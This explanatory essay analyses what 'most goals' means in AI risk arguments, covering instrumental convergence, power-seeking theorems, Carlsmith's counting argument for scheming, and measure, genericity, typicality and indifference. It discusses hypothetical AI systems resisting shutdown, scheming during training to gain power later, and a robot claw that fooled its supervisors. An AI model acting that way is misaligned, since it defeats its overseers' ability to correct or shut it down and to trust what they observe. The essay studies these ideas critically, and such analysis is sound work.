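# What "most goals" means in arguments for AI risk: cardinality, measure, genericity and typicality

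## The risk arguments and the word "most"

Several well-known arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could endanger humanity rest on the claim that most goals, almost any goal or a wide range of goals would lead a sufficiently capable AI to do something dangerous, such as amassing resources, deceiving its developers or preventing people from switching it off. Nobody knows in advance what goals a future system will have, but such a claim, if true, would still allow people to make predictions about its behavior.

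A typical risk argument claims that most goals would lead an AI to resist shutdown. Whether this is true depends on what "most" means. Suppose an AI can either shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it bring about one of two results, A or B. The three possible outcomes can be ranked from best to worst, without ties, in six ways. Shutdown comes first in two of the six. In the other four, the AI does better by staying on, so by a count of rankings, most goals favor resisting shutdown.

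Now suppose that the developers train the AI to accept shutdown, and that nine times in ten their method produces one of the two rankings that put shutdown first. If we weight each ranking by how often training produces it, most goals favor shutting down, even though the six rankings and the AI's best choice under each are the same as before. If a goal can instead assign any number between 0 and 1 to each outcome, infinitely many goals favor shutdown and infinitely many oppose it. The two groups are the same size by the standard mathematical way of comparing infinite sets.

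### Agents and their goals

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) adopts a rough definition of an agent as a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and that acts in whatever way it believes will best achieve its goals. A language model becomes more of an agent when developers embed it in a larger program that takes an objective from a user, has the model draft a plan, carries out the plan and revises it as results come in.

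A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of tax returns. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill one out, but people with very different aims do it because not doing it would cause trouble that interferes with those aims.

Theorists usually represent an agent's final goals by a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent values more. When an action's outcome is uncertain, its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The standard assumption is that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Say the AI in the example values A at 1, shutdown at 0.5 and B at 0. If staying on leads to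 A with probability 0.6 and otherwise to B, staying on has an expected utility of 0.6, which is higher than 0.5, so the AI stays on. If the probability of A drops to 0.4, it shuts down. The same goal can favor different behavior in different situations. Maximizing expected utility is an assumption about how an agent pursues its goals, and it leaves open what the goals are.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, divides the world into states and uses a reward function R to assign a number to each one. A utility function in Tarsney's sense scores only where the agent ends up, while a reward function scores every state along the way. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects a total of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for which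 action to take in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total.

The goal space is the set of goals that the claim "most goals are dangerous" ranges over. If there are three outcomes, shutdown, A and B, and each has a utility between 0 and 1, the goal space is a cube. Each point in the cube is a goal, and its coordinates are the utilities of the three outcomes. Shutdown has the highest utility in one third of the cube's volume. Tarsney uses the same construction for any finite number of outcomes, with one dimension for each outcome.

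### How training produces a system with goals

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The output also depends on the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large network can have a trillion or more of them. Developers set the parameters by gradient descent. A program runs the network on a batch of examples, scores the output, works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the score, and then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that improves the score. Training repeats this step many times.

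Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe how language models are usually trained. First, in pretraining, the network learns to predict parts of its data. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the network's outputs, a reward function learned from those judgments scores new outputs, and training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the score.

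Nobody writes a goal into a network's parameters. If a trained network has a goal, it has one in Ngo and colleagues' sense, meaning that it consistently selects behavior by predicting whether the behavior will lead to some favored set of outcomes. They leave open how far networks without an explicit planning component work this way.

The resulting goal can also differ from what developers rewarded. Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening boxes, each of which required a key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training. When the researchers reversed the proportion, the trained agents kept competently collecting keys, most of which were useless for opening boxes.

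"Reward" therefore has two roles that are easy to confuse. In much theoretical work, the reward function represents the agent's goal. In training, reward is a signal for adjusting parameters, and the trained network may or may not care about it. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines a system that developers reward for getting gold coins. After training, it might value gold coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. It might also value paperclips and collect coins because doing well in training would help it get paperclips later. A system with any of these goals can earn high reward.

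Counting goals also differs from counting networks. Many parameter settings can compute the same function, so a goal that corresponds to few utility functions might correspond to many networks, or the reverse. The space of possible goals seems infinite, but Carlsmith points out that the number of possible networks of a given design is finite, because a real computer stores each parameter with limited precision.

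### Six arguments

In Bostrom's formulation, the orthogonality thesis is that an agent of nearly any intelligence could have "more or less any final goal", at least in principle, including the goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. People who worry about AI risk use the thesis to argue that a very capable system would not be benign merely because it is capable.

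Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain things, such as continuing to exist and keeping one's present goals from being altered, would improve an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An AI might therefore resist shutdown even if it didn't value its survival for its own sake.

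Power-seeking theorems are attempts to prove something like instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. It proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid states with no exit. Shutdown is often such a state. Death in the video game Pac-Man is another, and the result implies that optimal players tend to avoid dying immediately, even though most reward functions look nothing like the game's real scoring rule.

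The value fragility argument starts from the observation that human values have many parts. A powerful agent that shared all of them except the distaste for repetition might fill the future with one excellent experience, replayed endlessly. If several parts are indispensable in this way, a goal close to human values can still lead to a future worth almost nothing.

The argument from proxy failure begins with the difficulty of saying what one wants. Designers reward a measurable proxy instead, and a system that optimizes the proxy hard enough finds cases where the proxy differs from what they intended. Ngo and colleagues cite a robot claw that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to place itself between the ball and the camera. Human supervisors rewarded it because it appeared to be holding the ball. The concern is that almost any proxy would fail like this if a sufficiently capable system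 optimized it, with larger consequences.

The last argument concerns scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later. As Carlsmith sets out the counting argument, a system needs a fairly specific goal to perform well without scheming, whereas a schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time and perform equally well. In this sense there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

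### Three questions to ask of each

The risk arguments are all about goals, but "most" ranges over a different set in each. Turner and colleagues consider the ways of assigning rewards to the states of a finite environment. Carlsmith's argument is about models that already earn high reward, a much smaller group. The value fragility argument is partly about goals that closely resemble human values. A result about one of these sets need not hold for another.

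What most rankings favor also depends on how a theorist describes the possible outcomes. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing a single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states. An agent can enter Dreamland but never leave, and does nothing there except, for instance, count sheep. If ten such states replace shutdown in the example above, there are twelve outcomes, and a Dreamland state comes first in five sixths of the rankings. Most rankings then favor entering Dreamland, although the effect on everyone outside it is the same as shutdown.

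Readers noticed early on that such claims need a specified set. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a 2009 discussion thread about value fragility, one commenter replied that the claim was not properly defined without an enumeration of the possible utility functions. Another objected that "vast majority" needs an appropriate measure, meaning a rule for how much weight each possibility gets.

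The next step is to identify the reading of "most" that the conclusion requires, which is the weakest one on which it follows. A reading is a precise sense of the word, for example that dangerous goals outnumber other goals, that they have more than half of the weight under a stated measure, or only that at least one exists. A single possible agent that is intelligent and dangerous is enough to show that intelligence does not guarantee good behavior. Much more is needed to show that the next system will probably resist shutdown, including some link between the measure and how developers produce systems.

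Thorstad argues that the case for existential catastrophe also needs agents that are likely to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and that the usefulness of power for many goals is a much weaker claim. He notes that money is useful for many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

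The last question is how strong a reading the proof or evidence establishes. An author's choice of words is a poor guide to this. Bostrom introduces instrumental convergence with the phrase "almost any final goal" but writes "a wide range of final goals" in the formal statement directly below. Tarsney paraphrases the idea as a claim about "most" final goals and then models it with a randomly generated utility function. These claims differ in strength, and only the reasoning behind them shows which one is justified.

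Turner and colleagues are unusually explicit that their "most" is a count over the orbit of a reward function, meaning all the functions that result from reassigning the same rewards to different states. They note that this gives every member of the orbit equal weight, and that designers may be more likely to specify some members than others.

An argument has a gap when the reading of "most" that its support establishes does not imply the reading its conclusion requires. The support could then be sound and the conclusion either true or false. In the example with six rankings, the count of four to two does not show what a trained AI will do. If training yields a shutdown-first ranking nine times in ten, the AI will probably accept shutdown, and if it yields a stay-on ranking nine times in ten, the AI will probably resist. The count is the same in both cases, so it is no better a reason to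 predict resistance in the case where that prediction is right.

Critics of the risk arguments mostly claim only that the arguments lack enough support. Thorstad concludes that the leading defenses of instrumental convergence do not establish the strong version that the catastrophe argument needs. Tarsney fairly reads this as a finding that support is missing, not as an argument that power-seeking will not happen, and he tries to supply some of that support with his own proofs. He concludes that instrumental convergence contains at least an element of truth but may be of limited use for predicting what an agent will do.

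## Four exact senses of "most"

The shutdown example is small enough to work through under every reading of "most". Outcome A is shutting down, and B and C are the outcomes the AI can choose between if it stays on. A goal is again a point (a, b, c) in the cube of utilities. The AI does best by shutting down if a is the largest of the three, and by staying on if b or c is larger than a. If a equals the larger of b and c, the AI is indifferent.

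Anyone who says that most goals favor staying on is comparing the sizes of two sets, the goals that favor it and the goals that don't. Volchan (2006) notes in *Probability as typicality* that mathematicians commonly use three notions of size: cardinality, which is the number of points; measure, which generalizes length and volume; and genericity, which is topological. The fourth sense, typicality, comes from the philosophy of statistical physics. It usually relies on measure but requires much more than a majority.

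### Counting goals

On the cardinality reading, most goals have a property if more goals have it than lack it. For a finite list this is ordinary counting, and four of the six rankings of A, B and C favor staying on. Even here, the result depends on what counts as a separate goal. If we allow ties, there are thirteen rankings. Seven favor staying on, three favor shutdown and three leave the AI indifferent, so the majority shrinks from two thirds to just over half.

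By the standard definition, two infinite sets have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. Pairing each x with x/10 matches every number between 0 and 1 with a number between 0 and 0.1, so the short interval has as many points as the long one.

The same trick works in the cube. We can pair each goal (a, b, c) with the goal (0.9 + a/10, b/10, c/10). The partner values A at 0.9 or more and the other outcomes at 0.1 or less, so it favors shutdown. There are therefore at least as many shutdown-favoring goals as goals in the whole cube, and there can't be more, because they are part of it. Exchanging the roles of A and B proves the same for staying on. So equally many goals favor shutdown and staying on, and this remains true if staying on offers 999 alternatives instead of two.

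Crane and Wilhelm (2019), in *The Logic of Typicality*, give a variant in which a property is typical if it has fewer exceptions than the whole set has members. They restrict it to infinite sets because it would be far too lenient for finite ones. If only one of six rankings favored shutdown, the five exceptions would still be fewer than six, so favoring shutdown would count as typical.

### Weighing goals

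A measure assigns weights to sets of goals so that the weights of non-overlapping sets add up. If the whole goal space has weight 1, then in the measure sense "most goals have the property" means that the goals with the property weigh more than one half. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero weight, though they can still exist. For example, the indifferent goals form sheets inside the cube, and a sheet has no volume, so by volume almost all goals favor one option or the other.

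Volume is also the measure we get by drawing the three utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For a given value of a, b and c each have probability a of falling below it, so the probability that both do is a². The average of a² over all values of a is 1/3, so shutdown is best in one third of the cube and staying on is best in the other two thirds.

This matches the count of rankings because of a symmetry. Each ranking without ties corresponds to one wedge of the cube, and swapping the utilities of two outcomes maps one wedge onto another. If such swaps leave a measure unchanged and ties have measure zero, all six wedges have equal measure. Tarsney requires this symmetry of the distribution from which he draws an agent's utility function, because someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals has no reason to treat one outcome differently from another. He also requires the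 distribution to be regular, meaning that it assigns positive probability to every part of the cube with positive volume.

The two-thirds figure depends on the symmetry. Suppose the utility of A is still spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the utilities of B and C are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, perhaps because the designers made the AI care little about anything it could achieve by staying on. With probability 0.9, the utility of A is above 0.1, so shutdown is best. In the remaining tenth of cases, all three utilities are spread evenly over the same range, and shutdown is best one time in three. Overall, shutdown is best with probability 0.9 + 0.1/3, or about 0.93.

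This skewed distribution isn't regular, since it gives no weight to goals that value B at 0.5. But if we draw from it 99 times in 100 and from the whole cube otherwise, every part of the cube gets some weight, and shutdown is still best with probability 0.93. So even if we require a regular measure, whether most goals favor staying on or shutting down depends on which one we choose.

### Genericity

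Topology describes which points lie near each other, without using weights. A set of goals is open if every goal in it stays in it under any small enough change. It is dense if every possible goal has members of the set as close to it as we like. If a set is both open and dense, we can move any outside goal into it with a change as small as we like, and the goal will then stay in the set under any small enough further change.

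On the genericity reading, most goals have a property if it holds on a comeager set. A set is comeager if it contains every goal that belongs to all the sets in some countable list (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) of open dense sets. Its complement is called meager. The definition allows a whole list of sets so that if each of countably many properties is generic, having all of them is generic too. *Adaptation of the generic PDE's results to the notion of prevalence* (2008), a paper on differential equations, includes this among the features of a good notion of "almost always". By a theorem of René Baire, a comeager set in a space like the cube is always dense, and therefore never empty.

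Favoring staying on is not generic. The goals with a above 0.9 and b and c below 0.1 form a small open region, and they all favor shutdown. A comeager set would have to contain some goals in that region, so the set of goals that favor staying on is not comeager. The same argument with A and B exchanged proves that favoring shutdown isn't generic either. Having a preference between the two options is generic, because the goals that have one form an open dense set.

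Adding more alternatives does not change this. With 999 alternatives, the goals that value A above 0.9 and everything else below 0.1 take up only 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the volume. But they still fill an open region, and one open region of exceptions rules out genericity.

### Where the three notions of size disagree

Some standard sets of numbers between 0 and 1, which we can think of as possible utilities for A, show how much these readings can differ.

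The Cantor set is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after removing its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. The length left after n steps is (2/3)ⁿ, which tends to 0, so the Cantor set has length zero. But each infinite sequence of choices between a left piece and a right piece leads to a different point in the set, and there are as many such sequences as there are numbers between 0 and 1. The numbers outside the Cantor set therefore have all of the length and form an open dense set, yet they do not outnumber the ones inside it. Similarly, a property can be generic and hold for almost all goals in the measure sense, even if the goals that have it do not outnumber the goals that lack it.

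Removing less from the interval between 0 and 1 produces a fat Cantor set. The first step removes a middle piece of length 1/12, the second removes a piece of length 1/144 from the middle of each of the two remaining intervals, and the third removes 1/1,728 from each of the next four. The removed pieces add up to 1/12 + 2/144 + 4/1,728 + …, which is 1/10, so the remaining set has length 0.9. It contains no interval, because every interval eventually loses its middle, and mathematicians call such a closed set nowhere dense. So most numbers between 0 and 1, measured by length, belong to the fat Cantor set, even though not belonging to it is a generic property.

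The Liouville numbers are an extreme case of this disagreement. A Liouville number is an irrational number that fractions approximate extremely well. For every n, some fraction p/q with q at least 2 lies within 1/qⁿ of it. One example is 0.110001000…, which has a 1 in the decimal places numbered by the factorials (1, 2, 6, 24, 120, …) and a 0 everywhere else. For a fixed n, the numbers that lie within 1/qⁿ of some p/q form an open set, which is dense because it contains every fraction. The Liouville numbers are the irrational numbers that belong to all of these open dense sets, so they are comeager.

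Their total length is nevertheless zero. There are at most q + 1 fractions with denominator q between 0 and 1, and the interval around each has width 2/qⁿ. For a given n, the total length of the intervals is therefore at most the sum of 2(q + 1)/qⁿ over all q ≥ 2. This sum shrinks toward zero as n grows, and the Liouville numbers lie inside the intervals for every n.

| Numbers between 0 and 1 | How many, compared with the whole interval | Length | Topological size |
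|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | Fewer | 0 | Meager |
| Cantor set | As many | 0 | Meager |
| Fat Cantor set | As many | 0.9 | Meager |
| Liouville numbers | As many | 0 | Comeager |

These examples carry over to the cube. Valuing A at a Liouville number is a generic property of goals, but the goals that have it form a set of measure zero. *Prevalence* (Hunt, Sauer and Yorke, 1992) points out that many properties are generic in finite-dimensional spaces but have low probability. Its example is the Diophantine numbers, which fractions approximate poorly. They form a meager set that has the full length of every interval.

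The cardinality reading does imply the other two in the cube under certain conditions. If a property has fewer exceptions than there are goals in the cube, and the exceptions form a set that can be built from open sets in countably many steps, then the exceptions are countable. A single goal has zero volume and is nowhere dense, so a countable set of goals has zero volume and is meager. The implication for measure can fail if a single goal has positive weight. For example, if a training process always produced the same goal, that goal would have all the weight, and all the other goals together would have none, although they vastly outnumber it.

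In a finite goal space, the cardinality reading is the same as the measure reading with equal weights. If none of the six rankings counts as "near" another, the only dense set is the set of all six, so "generic" means "without exception".

"Generic" and "almost all by volume" coincide when an AI has finitely many options and outcomes. A set like the Liouville numbers, for which the two senses differ, takes infinitely many conditions to define, but such an AI compares only finitely many expected utilities. The goals that favor a given option therefore fill a region with flat sides. If the exceptions to a claim about most goals contain a small cube, they have volume and the claim isn't generic. Otherwise they lie on thin sheets, which have no volume, and the claim holds in both senses.

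The two can differ if goals range over infinitely many outcomes, such as all the endless histories a world could have. The goal space then has infinitely many dimensions, and *Dimension and measure for generic continuous images* (2012) notes that no useful counterpart of volume exists there. Hunt and colleagues designed prevalence as a substitute. They define a set as negligible if some probability distribution on a compact set (roughly, a closed set of limited extent) gives probability zero to the negligible set and every shifted copy of it. A property is prevalent if the set of exceptions is negligible. Prevalence and genericity can conflict. For a quantity that arises as a limit, the 2012 paper's rule of thumb is that genericity favors divergence and prevalence favors convergence. A theorem about "generic" goals over endless histories would therefore not establish what holds for "almost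 every" goal in the probabilistic sense.

### Typicality

Gas released in one corner of a box spreads out until it fills the box evenly. The laws of mechanics allow exceptions, since some arrangements of the molecules' positions and velocities would keep the gas from ever settling. In the late nineteenth century, Ludwig Boltzmann explained the spreading by arguing that the overwhelming majority of arrangements lead to an even spread fairly soon. Philosophers of physics call such behavior typical.

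*On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (Baldovin, Gradenigo and colleagues, 2024) calls a property typical in a set if the members that have it have a total weight of at least 1 − ε under a "suitable" measure, where ε is much smaller than 1. In the paper, a suitable measure is uniform and not contrived, and in physics it must also stay the same as the system evolves, because what is typical should not change with time. This last condition lets physicists justify their choice of measure without appealing to the conclusion they hope to reach. Likewise, the typicality reading of "most goals" requires that the exceptions have negligible weight and that the measure be justified independently of the conclusion.

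Crane and Wilhelm think that how small ε must be to count as negligible depends on context. They suggest that it might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for physicists who study gases and only 10⁻⁴ for biologists who study how cells transport ions. They treat one half as the natural upper limit on ε. Below that limit, a typical property always satisfies the measure reading under the same measure. But a property can satisfy the measure reading without being typical, as in the shutdown example, where a weight of two thirds leaves far too many exceptions.

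If shutdown has 999 alternatives instead of two, each of the 1,000 outcomes is equally likely to be the best under independent uniform utilities. Staying on is then better for 99.9% of utility functions. That counts as typical if we tolerate one exception in a thousand and have independent grounds for the uniform measure. Meeting the biologists' tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would take 9,999 alternatives. Exceptions are far rarer in gases. Baldovin and colleagues estimate that for a system of everyday size, the share of states outside equilibrium is about one in 10¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

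In *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019) use π to distinguish typicality from high probability, which many people treat as the same thing. As far as anyone can tell, each digit turns up in π about a tenth of the time, as it does in most numbers between 3 and 4. But nobody drew π at random, and calculating it again would produce the same digits. In this respect π is typical without being the result of any chance process. Probability in the narrow sense, as they use the term, describes how often each result comes up when someone repeats a procedure. If developers trained a thousand systems and recorded their goals, the frequencies would be probabilities in this sense, but the volume of a region of the cube need not be.

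Typicality also belongs to properties, not to individual cases. Volchan considers all sequences of 200 coin tosses. The overwhelming majority have between 50 and 150 heads, so a sequence of 200 heads is atypical, even though it has the same probability as every other sequence, 2⁻²⁰⁰. Hubert (2021), in *Reviving Frequentism*, says one should always ask "typical with respect to what?" A sequence can be typical in its number of heads and atypical in some other way. Likewise, each goal in the cube has weight zero, but that is no reason to call it atypical.

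Typicality also differs from probability in whether exact values are meaningful. Baldovin and colleagues hold that a statement such as P(A) = 1/3 makes sense for a real probability but has no significance for a measure used only to make "most" precise. By that standard, it is uninformative that shutdown is best in one third of the cube. An argument that relies on a share of two thirds needs a measure whose exact values matter, so it needs to justify its measure better than a typicality argument does. Wilhelm, in *Typicality First*, describes typicality as how much of something is a certain way, and probability as how likely an event is. In his view, typicality guides what to believe and probability guides how confident to be.

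Because only extreme values count, typicality doesn't require a single correct measure. Goldstein and colleagues note that π is presumably typical relative to the uniform distribution between 3 and 4, the uniform distribution between 0 and 10, and some bell curves. They add that the measures must not differ too much, a condition that matters for goals. Suppose there are 999 alternatives to shutdown, and their utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 while shutdown's is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then best with probability 0.9001. Mixing in the uniform distribution one time in a hundred, as before, only lowers this to about 0.89. The mixed measure and volume assign zero to exactly the same sets of goals, yet the goals that favor shutdown are a negligible exception by volume and the large majority by the mixed measure.

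Werndl (2013), in *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems*, avoids such conflicts with a stricter test. A typicality measure should give a set weight 1 exactly when every probability distribution of interest does. All measures that pass this test make the same sets typical, so it doesn't matter which one we use. If both volume and the mixed distribution are of interest, neither staying on nor shutting down is typical by this test, whether there are two alternatives or 999. Not being indifferent is typical, because both distributions give it weight 1.

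In physics, a measure is easier to justify if it is stable under the laws of motion. The goals in the cube have no known law of motion, so a typicality claim about them needs other support. That support could come from Tarsney's appeal to ignorance or from the distribution of goals that training produces. Either might support the typicality claim without justifying an expectation about a particular system.

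Typicality explanations are controversial even in physics. Frigg (2009), in *Typicality and the approach to equilibrium in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics*, distinguishes three versions that their supporters had conflated, and concludes that two of them fail because they leave out how the system moves. Frigg and Werndl (2012), in *Demystifying typicality*, try to fill this gap by arguing that the laws of motion for gases typically have a suitable mixing-like property, using "typically" in a topological sense. Mathematical analysts also often use "typical" to mean that a property holds on a comeager set, so readers can't tell from the word alone which notion of size an author means.

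### Existence and possibility

The existential reading is much weaker, since it requires only one goal in the goal space to have the property. The goal (1, 0, 0), which values shutdown at 1 and everything else at 0, shows that some goals favor shutdown, and (0, 1, 0) shows that some favor staying on. In the cube, all four senses of "most" imply the existential reading, because a set that outnumbers its exceptions or has more than half the measure can't be empty, and Baire's theorem rules out an empty comeager set. The existential reading doesn't imply any of the four senses. A single point has no volume, so the existence of (1, 0, 0) is compatible with any share of goals that favor shutdown, from zero to one.

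On the modal reading, an agent with such a goal is possible. That doesn't follow from the goal being a point in the cube. Some points have coordinates with endless digits that follow no rule, and a digital system with limited memory could not store such a utility exactly. The cube also leaves out some possible goals. An AI might mind being shut down by a person but not mind a power cut, and a cube with a single coordinate for shutdown has no point for that goal. To get from the existential reading to the modal one, we have to assume that some possible agent could have the goal in question. To go the other way, we have to assume that the goal space includes it.

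## From "most goals" to "probably"

Even if most goals favor staying on in one of these exact senses, predicting that a particular AI will probably stay on requires a further premise about how that AI came to have its goal. The simplest is that the goal is like a random draw from the goal space, in which the chance of each set of goals equals its weight. We can expect a given lottery ticket to lose because most tickets lose and every ticket has the same chance. Without equal chances, a large majority can be irrelevant. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), a critique of the counting argument for scheming, gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads in 600 of 1,000 tosses. Almost all possible values for its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6.

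Probabilities need not match weights exactly. Suppose that no set of goals is more than k times as probable as its weight. A set of exceptions with weight w then has a probability of at most kw. With two alternatives to shutdown, the goals that favor shutdown take up a third of the volume, so staying on is guaranteed to be more probable only if k is below 1.5. With 999 alternatives, the goals that favor shutdown take up a thousandth of the volume, and any k below 500 is enough. But even a limit of 500 is easy to exceed in a space with so many dimensions. The skewed distribution from the previous section, which confined the utilities of the 999 alternatives to a tenth of their range, makes some regions 10⁹⁹⁹ times as probable as their volume.

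Facts about training could support a premise of this kind, but some arguments instead assume that because we have no idea which goal a future system will have, we should spread probability evenly over the possible goals.

### The principle of indifference

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave this reasoning its usual name, the principle of indifference, in 1921. His formulation, quoted in Shackel's *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, is that several alternatives have equal probability relative to what we know if we know of no reason to favor one over another. If we know of no reason to favor any of a die's six faces, each gets a probability of 1/6. These probabilities are epistemic, meaning they describe how much reason someone has to believe something, and they need not match how often it happens.

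Keynes warned that the principle can lead to contradictions. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, retells Keynes's example of a book we have never seen. We have no more reason to think that its cover is red than that it isn't, so the probability of red is 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for black and 1/2 for blue, and the three add up to more than 1. Similar reasoning would give a future AI a 1/2 chance of sharing human values, because it either shares them or doesn't.

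Applying the principle only to the most finely divided list of possibilities doesn't help with colors, because they form a continuum, which has no finest division. Rival groupings can also conflict when the possibilities are finite. Norton describes a diamond-shaped board with 13 squares, arranged in rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 and columns of the same lengths. Someone has picked a square by an unknown method. If each row has probability 1/5, then the top square and the bottom square each have probability 1/5. Both lie in the central column, so that column has a probability of at least 2/5, but indifference between the columns would give it 1/5.

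### Bertrand's chord problem

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known difficulty in 1888. Suppose someone draws an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then chooses a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. In the usual version, the problem is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

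Let the circle have radius 1. A chord whose midpoint is at distance d from the center has length 2√(1 − d²). The sides of the triangle are at distance 1/2 from the center, so a chord is longer than a side exactly when d is less than 1/2.

One way to choose a chord is to pick its two endpoints at random on the circle. By symmetry, we can place the triangle with a corner at the first endpoint. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side if its other endpoint lands on the arc opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3.

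We could also pick a random direction from the center, pick a distance d uniformly between 0 and 1, and draw the chord at right angles to the radius at that distance. Half of the possible distances are below 1/2, so the probability is 1/2.

Or we could pick the chord's midpoint evenly over the area of the disc, since every point except the center is the midpoint of exactly one chord. The midpoints of the longer chords fill a disc with half the radius and therefore a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

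The three methods give different distributions for the same number, d. The probability that d is below x is (2/π) arcsin x with random endpoints, x with random distances and x² with random midpoints. A distribution that is uniform over distance is not uniform over area, and vice versa.

Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed. The physicist Edwin Jaynes disagreed. The question doesn't mention the circle's orientation, size or position, so he looked for an answer that doesn't depend on them and arrived at 1/2. But Alon Drory, quoted in R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes' principle of transformation groups* (2015), argues that each of the three answers follows from exactly those symmetries. Shackel and Rowbottom (2019) conclude in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle* that replacing indifference with the maximum entropy principle, another rule for choosing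 probabilities, doesn't help either.

Goals raise the same problem. If we spread the utilities of shutdown and its two alternatives evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown is best one time in three. But whether the AI chooses shutdown depends on only two numbers, the utility of shutdown and the utility of the better alternative. If we spread these two numbers evenly instead, shutdown is best half the time. Not knowing the AI's goal gives us no reason to prefer one description over the other.

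As Shackel explains, being indifferent over a continuum means assigning equal probability to sets of equal measure. We need a measure before we can apply the principle of indifference, so the principle can't provide one.

### Why cardinality and genericity don't give probabilities

A count of goals leads to a probability only if the goals are equally likely, and for some goal spaces that is impossible. Computer programs, for example, can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Their probabilities must total 1, but if they were all equal, the total would be zero if each was zero and infinite otherwise. So if a goal is anything a program can specify, no ordinary probability distribution gives all goals the same probability. Shackel notes that one could drop the rule that probabilities add up over infinite lists, but considers this a severe restriction. In larger spaces such as the cube,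 the number of goals doesn't determine their probability either. As many goals favor shutdown as favor staying on, but the probability of shutdown could still be anything from 0 to 1.

Genericity doesn't make a property probable either. Valuing A at a Liouville number is generic but has zero volume, and every other probability distribution on the cube also gives probability zero to some generic property. In a similar construction, we number the goals in a countable dense set whose members all have probability zero, and surround the nth goal with an open region whose probability is at most ε/2ⁿ. The goals that lie in at least one such region for each of ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on form a comeager set with probability zero.

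A proof that a property is generic therefore doesn't show that the property has any chance of holding. We would also need to know that the exceptions lie on thin sheets and that the AI's goal has no chance of landing exactly on one. The second condition could fail, because developers who try to make an AI indifferent between shutdown and staying on are aiming at such a sheet.

### Does ignorance justify a probability?

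Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference altogether. It seems to work for dice only because people build dice to land on each face equally often. If we were indifferent between all the angles at which a die could come to rest, we would expect to see dice balanced on their corners. And if we divide the possibilities into an event happening and not happening, every event has a 50% chance. Belrose and Pope conclude that even if there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, that is no reason to expect training to produce a schemer.

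Norton accepts that we should treat alternatives alike if we have no reason to prefer one, but denies that this must mean giving them equal probabilities. For someone in complete ignorance, he argues, every claim that could be either true or false has the same support. "The AI likes B best" would then have as much support as "the AI likes B or C best". Probabilities can't represent this, because the probability of "B or C" is the sum of the probabilities of B and C. If Norton is right, complete ignorance about an AI's goals doesn't justify saying that it will probably resist shutdown, or that it probably won't.

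Huemer (2009) argues in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* that we can assign probabilities without evidence. If we have no more reason to believe one alternative than another, we have equal reason to believe each, so their epistemic probabilities, which only measure reasons, are equal. He adds that we couldn't learn from evidence without such prior probabilities. The probability of a hypothesis h given evidence e is P(h and e)/P(e). If these quantities have no values before we look at any evidence, then h has no probability afterwards, however much evidence we collect. Someone who rejects all prior probabilities therefore couldn't call even an extensively tested AI probably safe. This is a good argument for having some prior, but it doesn't favor one that spreads probability evenly over goals.

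### Huemer's restriction

To avoid contradictions like Bertrand's, Huemer proposes that we assign equal probabilities only "at the most explanatorily basic level". Causes are more basic than effects, and parts are more basic than wholes. Suppose someone drew a red, blue or green marble from a bag, then switched a lamp on if the marble was red and off otherwise. The marble's color explains the lamp's state, so we assign equal probabilities to the three colors rather than to the lamp's two states, and the probability that the lamp is on is 1/3.

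The restriction also settles some continuous cases. Sue's 100-mile drive took between one and two hours. If we are indifferent about the duration, the probability that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If we are indifferent about her average speed, which was between 50 and 100 miles per hour, it is 2/3. Huemer chooses 2/3, because her speed explains how long the trip took.

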